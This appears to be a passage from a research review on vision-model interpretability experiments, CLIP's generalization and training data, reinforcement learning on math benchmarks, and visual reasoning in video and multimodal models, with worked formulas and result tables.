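Defenders can reply that nobody should use visualizations alone. Chris Olah and colleagues, who developed the method tested in these studies, had written that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and recommended combining it with other evidence, such as photographs. Geirhos and colleagues agree, and suggest using visualizations to explore hypotheses but not to confirm them. In the causal experiment, however, a mixture of photographs and visualizations helped participants no more than photographs alone.

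### Larger networks and an automatic score

Larger networks might be easier to understand, because they have room to give each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check.

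With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all the networks. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison and the one used in the earlier experiments. Photographs again helped more than visualizations. The largest of these networks is small by current standards, so the study covers only part of today's range of network sizes.

Even the 80% accuracy depended on an easy task. When the researchers replaced the most extreme candidates with slightly less extreme ones for two networks, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and came close to chance with visualizations. People had learned something about the images that activate a unit most, but much less about how the unit behaves in general.

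Human experiments are also expensive. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program that compares images using DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of visual similarity.

Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating references, q⁺ the correct candidate and q⁻ the wrong one. The average similarity between a candidate q and a set of references E is s(q,E). The estimated probability of a correct choice is

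p = σ( α [ (s(q⁺,E⁺) − s(q⁺,E⁻)) − (s(q⁻,E⁺) − s(q⁻,E⁻)) ] )

where σ converts any number into a probability and α is a positive constant fitted to a small sample of human results. Suppose the correct candidate has similarities of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the wrong candidate has 0.35 and 0.40. The expression in square brackets is then 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35. This is positive, so the program favours the correct candidate. A unit's score, called the Machine Interpretability Score, is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

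The score correlated closely with the human results, at 0.98 for averages over whole networks and 0.80 for individual units, where noise in the human data limits any score's correlation to about 0.82. In a stronger test, the researchers computed the score for units that nobody had tested. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of two networks and gave the task to 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

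The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In one network followed through training, the score peaked after the first pass through the data and then declined. The researchers suspect that units first detect simple features such as colours and later respond to more complicated patterns. If so, a high score can mean that a unit detects something simple, which is not always what a developer wants.

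All these experiments examine single units in image networks. But a network may spread one feature over many units and use each unit for several features. Sparse autoencoders try to separate such features, and people who prefer them see the poor results for single units as a reason to study something else. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their score to two kinds of sparse autoencoder, they found no systematic advantage over the original units. This was a first exploratory analysis of vision models, so it is weak evidence about language models, where researchers use sparse autoencoders most.

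Newer visualization methods also target these spread-out features. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated images for 100 sparse autoencoder features without knowing which method had produced each image. The paper's new method received the highest ratings. But the raters judged how clearly the images showed a shared concept and did not have to predict what activates the feature, so the ratings don't show whether the images help people make that prediction.

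For language models, automatic scoring usually begins with a model that describes a feature in words. The next step is to test whether the description predicts the feature's activity, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a rule that ignored the explanation beat language model scorers on every dataset of one common type that it examined, because the way the data was constructed gave away the answers. The Machine Interpretability Score works differently, but this result shows why its check with new participants matters.

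### Comparing human and machine errors

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images, which suggests that they use different information. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Wichmann introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), measures how much their errors overlap beyond chance. It also counts images that both observers get right, but it is named for errors because they are rarer and reveal more.

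Error consistency is κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, for an expected agreement of 0.68. If they are actually both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, the observed agreement is 0.80, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A value of 1 would mean that they fail on the same images, and 0 that they agree no more than chance predicts.

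In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved that when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the proportion of images on which one copies the other's success or failure, performing independently on the rest. The network in the example behaves as if it copied the person on 37.5% of the images. When accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1, however similar the observers are otherwise.

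They also warned that the measure is noisy. Even with 400 trials, a 95% confidence interval can span 0.2, roughly the difference earlier work had found between people and machines. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 benchmark by Geirhos, Brendel and others that compared 52 networks with people. They confirmed its main conclusion that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people. But the confidence intervals of networks ranked next to each other overlapped, so the data could not show which was more human-like. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

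The same benchmark seemed to favour generative models, which learn to produce images. Google's image generator Imagen had the most human-like errors when researchers used it as a classifier. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They shrank or blurred the input to a CLIP model, an ordinary classifier trained on images and captions, without retraining it.

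| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shape bias is the share of answers that match an object's shape rather than its texture when the two conflict, excluding answers that match neither. Blurring raised CLIP's shape bias to the human level and halved the gap in error consistency that had remained between Imagen and humans. Almost all the other networks tested also improved.

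Wolff and colleagues attribute this to the human eye and early visual processing, which also filter out fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds, as in the benchmark. A filter based on measurements of human contrast sensitivity worked about as well as the best blur. Part of the gain may come from lower accuracy, since blurring reduced CLIP's accuracy to the human level, and κ can be higher when accuracies are closely matched. The result weakens one argument that human-like vision needs a generative model. It doesn't test the claim by Brady and colleagues that a decoder helps with new combinations of objects.

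In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared people and machines on images with less familiar distortions. An older test set, ImageNet-C, uses distortions such as blur and noise, which already appear in the training data of models trained on web images. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions, including mosaics made of other pictures, bent vertical lines and overlapping geometric shapes, and applied each at five strengths to photographs from 16 categories, producing about 131,000 images.

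Nineteen participants completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose a category, and could earn a bonus for good performance. The researchers also tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. The best models matched or outperformed the best participants, whereas people had usually done better in earlier comparisons of this kind. Li and colleagues had deliberately included distortions that are hard for people, so the result doesn't mean that models now recognize every unfamiliar image better than people do.

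### Use outside the group

Error consistency has the clearest outside use. Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain, includes error consistency with the people in the 2021 benchmark. The warning about noise applies there too, because Klein and colleagues found that, below the leader, any of the top ten networks on this measure could be the second best. A 2025 paper by Shashwat Goel and others adapts the measure to language models, but Bethge is a co-author, so it is not fully independent of Tübingen.

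Other researchers also test explanations on people. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes computed measures of how clear a concept is and whether it mixes several meanings, and compares them with human judgments in user studies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines an explanation's usefulness as the increase in people's chance of correctly predicting a model's behaviour. By that definition, the usefulness of visualizations in the causal experiment was about 7 percentage points. These similarities are weak evidence of influence because Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had already proposed in 2017 that explanations be evaluated with prediction tasks, and the Tübingen experiments build on their proposal.

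## Experiments on training data and unfamiliar inputs

The group's early work on unfamiliar inputs mostly used datasets whose contents the researchers knew. A digit classifier developed in 2019 in work led by Schott resisted small adversarial changes and still classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly. In 2020 Rusak and others found that training a network on images with added random noise also made it better at recognizing images damaged in other ways. On ImageNet-C, where only three of the 15 distortions are noise, this simple method matched the best earlier results. In a more discouraging 2022 study led by Schott, researchers trained more than 2,000 models on simple scenes with known factors, such as an object's size, and left out part of a factor's range. Models trained only on small and medium objects, for example, did poorly on large ones, whatever the training method.

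It is much harder to know what a training set contains when it has hundreds of millions of web images, so later work examined the training data itself.

### Near copies in CLIP's training data

A CLIP model classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. CLIP became known for high accuracy on test sets where networks trained on ImageNet do poorly, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. These images are out of distribution (OOD) for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they may not be OOD for CLIP, which was trained on images from the web, where drawings are common.

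In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested how much the similarity between training and test images matters by training new CLIP models on data from which they had removed images resembling the tests. They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of roughly 400 million captioned web images, and removed redundant images, leaving 199 million. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two images' representations in an existing CLIP model. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the test sketches that had a copy in LAION, but only 35% of those without a close counterpart.

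For each test image, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. If a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest ImageNet image, the filter removes a LAION sketch with a similarity of 0.8 but keeps a photograph with a similarity of 0.5. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to LAION so that, by this measure, each test image was exactly as unfamiliar to CLIP as to a network trained on ImageNet.

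| Training data | Images removed | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet, 201 million images | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

After similar images were removed from its training data, CLIP still scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, only about a tenth lower than before. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on photographs, would score roughly 14%, so CLIP kept about 85% of its advantage over such a network.

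However, the filter left many drawings in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested that it might remove a sketch of a dog but keep sketches of cats, and that CLIP could then combine the style of the cat sketches with what it had learned from photographs of dogs. This resembles the recombination in the group's theorems on compositional generalization. They also said they had not measured CLIP's true OOD performance, which would require removing a whole style. They doubted that anyone could define a style well enough to do this. For instance, a tattoo in a photograph might or might not count as a sketch.

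### Removing a whole style

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguished natural images from renditions by texture. Images that preserved fine texture, as photographs do, counted as natural. Those with flat or simplified textures, including most sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. Collages and other mixtures went into a third, ambiguous class.

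The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers to sort the rest of the dataset. Because they wanted clean datasets more than large ones, they set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were correct. This discarded well over half of LAION and left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. On separate test images, 95% of those accepted as natural were correct, which suggests that up to about three million of the 57 million are not natural images. The researchers also cleaned the test sets, because in several of them at least 5% of the images were from the wrong class.

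They then trained CLIP models on datasets of equal size. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data, 57 million images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP kept about 45% of its average accuracy on them. On most of the individual rendition test sets it kept around 40%, and this share hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. CLIP still generalized somewhat, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

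The two studies differ in emphasis because the 2023 study filtered out images close to particular test images, while the 2024 study removed renditions in general. Accuracy fell slightly in the first and by more than half in the second. When the researchers applied their new classifiers to the 2023 study's filtered dataset, they found that at least 6.4% of its images, more than 11 million, were still renditions.

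The 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 paper, though the two share most of their authors. Their measurements are compatible. Near copies of the test images explain little of CLIP's success, and familiarity with the style of those images explains much more. The later result undermines the earlier suggestion that CLIP had used the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features, because part of that diversity was the style that the tests were supposed to make unfamiliar.

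Neither experiment used a dataset as large as the original CLIP's, which had 400 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at that scale because the loss was stable across dataset sizes, which is reasonable but an extrapolation. Their classifiers also cover only one boundary between styles. LAION-C uses artificial distortions, so it doesn't need to draw such a boundary.

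### Training data and language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, carried this approach over to language models by changing one ingredient of training at a time. They compared a model's loss on general web text with its loss on test questions. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct text. Across many models, the two followed a curve of the form

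L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where L_text and L_test are the two losses, E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models with that training data can reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the results. Longer training moves a model along the curve. If a change in the ingredients puts the new models on a different curve, it has altered how well progress on ordinary text carries over to the test.

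The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved during training. Switching between three large text collections shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one collection moved it slightly. Replacing Llama's transformer design, which most language models share, with the very different Mamba design made little difference. How text was split into tokens usually had a minor effect, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost none.

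If this holds generally, two models trained on the same text to the same loss should do about equally well on the tests, even if they work differently inside. Architecture can still greatly affect how much computation it takes to reach that loss. The models the researchers trained for their main comparisons had only about 420 million parameters. A falling test loss also doesn't guarantee useful answers, since one Mamba model followed the curve on a set of difficult science questions but never exceeded chance accuracy.

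### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

After this initial training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. This might teach the model new skills, or only make it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Ordinary accuracy rises in both cases, so measuring it does not show which one happened.

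Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, therefore collected problems that the original models fail even after 1,024 attempts. They started with 53,682 competition problems and removed those that had ambiguous formats or that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts. They then took a random sample of the rest and, to make sure the reference answers were right, kept only problems for which OpenAI's o4-mini or GPT-5 mini reached the same answer. The final set has 181 problems that at least one of the smaller models tested could not solve, including 41 that none of the 11 base models solved. The problems cover standard high-school mathematics and have a median difficulty of 4 out of 10.

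Three models with 1.5 billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning, solved between 5% and 10% of the 115 problems that their common base model had failed. Skywork-OR1, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training encouraged more varied attempts, solved 21% of 99. Two Qwen3 models that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions solved 59% and 66%. Base models and training differed across these results, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that small models can learn to solve many of these problems.

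A model that fails a problem 1,024 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024. If reinforcement learning then raised its success rate to one in 100, the model would appear to have gained a new ability, although training had only strengthened an old one. The benchmark may therefore overstate how much reinforcement learning adds, so a low score on it is more informative than a high one.

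Later work on the same question has had mixed results. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt accuracy of the model Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, which suggests that its attempts had become less varied. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a net gain for models that look up information over several steps. The gain was smaller with an extra reward for trying new searches, when the model solved four new problems but no longer solved three that it had solved before. This is some evidence against the hope in *MATH-Beyond* that more exploration will produce new abilities, though the tasks are quite different.

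All these results describe fairly small models. The MATH-Beyond problems were within reach of stronger systems from the start, because the selection required it.

### Reasoning with video and images

Work on images has meanwhile moved from recognition to reasoning. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tested the video generator Veo 3 on tasks it had not been trained to do. They gave the model an image and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. In a maze task, for instance, the video had to show a red circle moving to a green one without crossing a wall.

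The study analysed 18,384 videos. The researchers made 12 videos per task for 62 of the tasks and judged success themselves, counting any success as a sign of ability. They measured seven other tasks more systematically. For four of these, the table shows Veo 3's best result in ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialized model |
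| Separating objects (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image editor Nano Banana |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | 93% | Around chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Veo 3 had appeared only about half a year after Veo 2, so progress was fast, but it was uneven. On visual analogies, Veo 3 could copy a change of color or size, but it scored below chance (one in three) when the change was a reflection or rotation. Rewording the prompt could change accuracy on a symmetry task by 40 to 64 percentage points. Scoring the best of ten attempts is generous, since a user who can't check the answers doesn't know which video to trust. The main comparisons are with other models, so they don't show how far Veo 3 was from human performance.

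A language model rewrites the user's prompt before Veo receives it, so the language model, rather than Veo, may have solved some tasks, such as a sudoku. Wiedemer and colleagues checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a navigation task from the image alone. They concluded that producing a video frame by frame can be a form of step-by-step reasoning.

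In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested whether pictures improve a model's reasoning. Most of the authors were in Tübingen, and Wiedemer proposed the initial idea. Their benchmark has five kinds of puzzle: fitting shapes into an outline, folding a chain of hinged shapes, predicting the holes in a folded sheet of paper, restoring a scrambled picture, and Rush Hour, in which the player moves cars to clear an exit. Each has five levels of difficulty, defined by the number of steps in the shortest solution. In Rush Hour the cars stand at odd angles, so a model cannot simply copy their positions into a grid.

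At the highest level, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and the other general models scored at or below chance on every task. Models that drew pictures while reasoning did no better overall than those that used only text. On Rush Hour, Veo 3.1 never exceeded chance, even though the scoring ignored small visual errors. Each of its videos cost $3.20, more than 60,000 times as much as a text answer from Gemini 2.5, which performed about as well.

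The human baseline comes from five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, playing Rush Hour. They had up to 30 seconds for each puzzle and solved more than 60% at the highest level. Gemini 3 performed about as well as the students would have with five to ten seconds per puzzle. The researchers wanted to measure top human performance, so the result doesn't show how an average person would do.

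Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 matched the human participants on Rush Hour when they were given exact coordinates instead of a picture, so they could work out the moves once they had the positions. The image-drawing models often made mistakes in their pictures, and these mistakes accumulated from step to step. Giving them correct pictures of every step helped a great deal with fitting shapes, but on other tasks they often failed to use them. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which answer only in text, benefited more from the same pictures. The weakness therefore seems to lie partly in the image-drawing models, and not in visual aids as such.

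The two studies don't directly conflict, but their interpretations differ. Wiedemer and colleagues showed that a video model can solve some visual tasks without special training, usually within ten attempts. They saw an advantage in solving visual problems visually, partly because Veo 3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on larger mazes. Zeller and colleagues found that making pictures doesn't yet consistently improve reasoning on harder puzzles with one answer each, so the maze result may not extend to other problems.

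Tests by other groups, mostly with still images, have also had mixed results. In a 2025 study by Li and others, the effect of visual steps varied. In another, by Zhou and others, visual steps helped on average, but their effect differed greatly between tasks.

### Visual errors in late 2026

The models in MentisOculi date from 2025, so its scores don't describe the newest systems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) includes results for 18 newer and older models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

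The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and similar questions. Occasional independent mistakes would produce much of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who relies on a model repeatedly, and it contrasts with the formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that Kelly and colleagues cite as an example of what AI can now do.

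Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That is a share of a small number of errors, not of all images, and the test's designers had looked for simple questions that models surprisingly fail. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which also appeared in November, collects 2,876 visual questions of this kind and likewise reports consistent weaknesses.

*Humanity's First Exam* found that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Zeller and colleagues had seen something similar on their puzzles, where GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens at its high reasoning setting with little change in accuracy. Longer reasoning is unlikely to help a model that has misread the positions in a picture.
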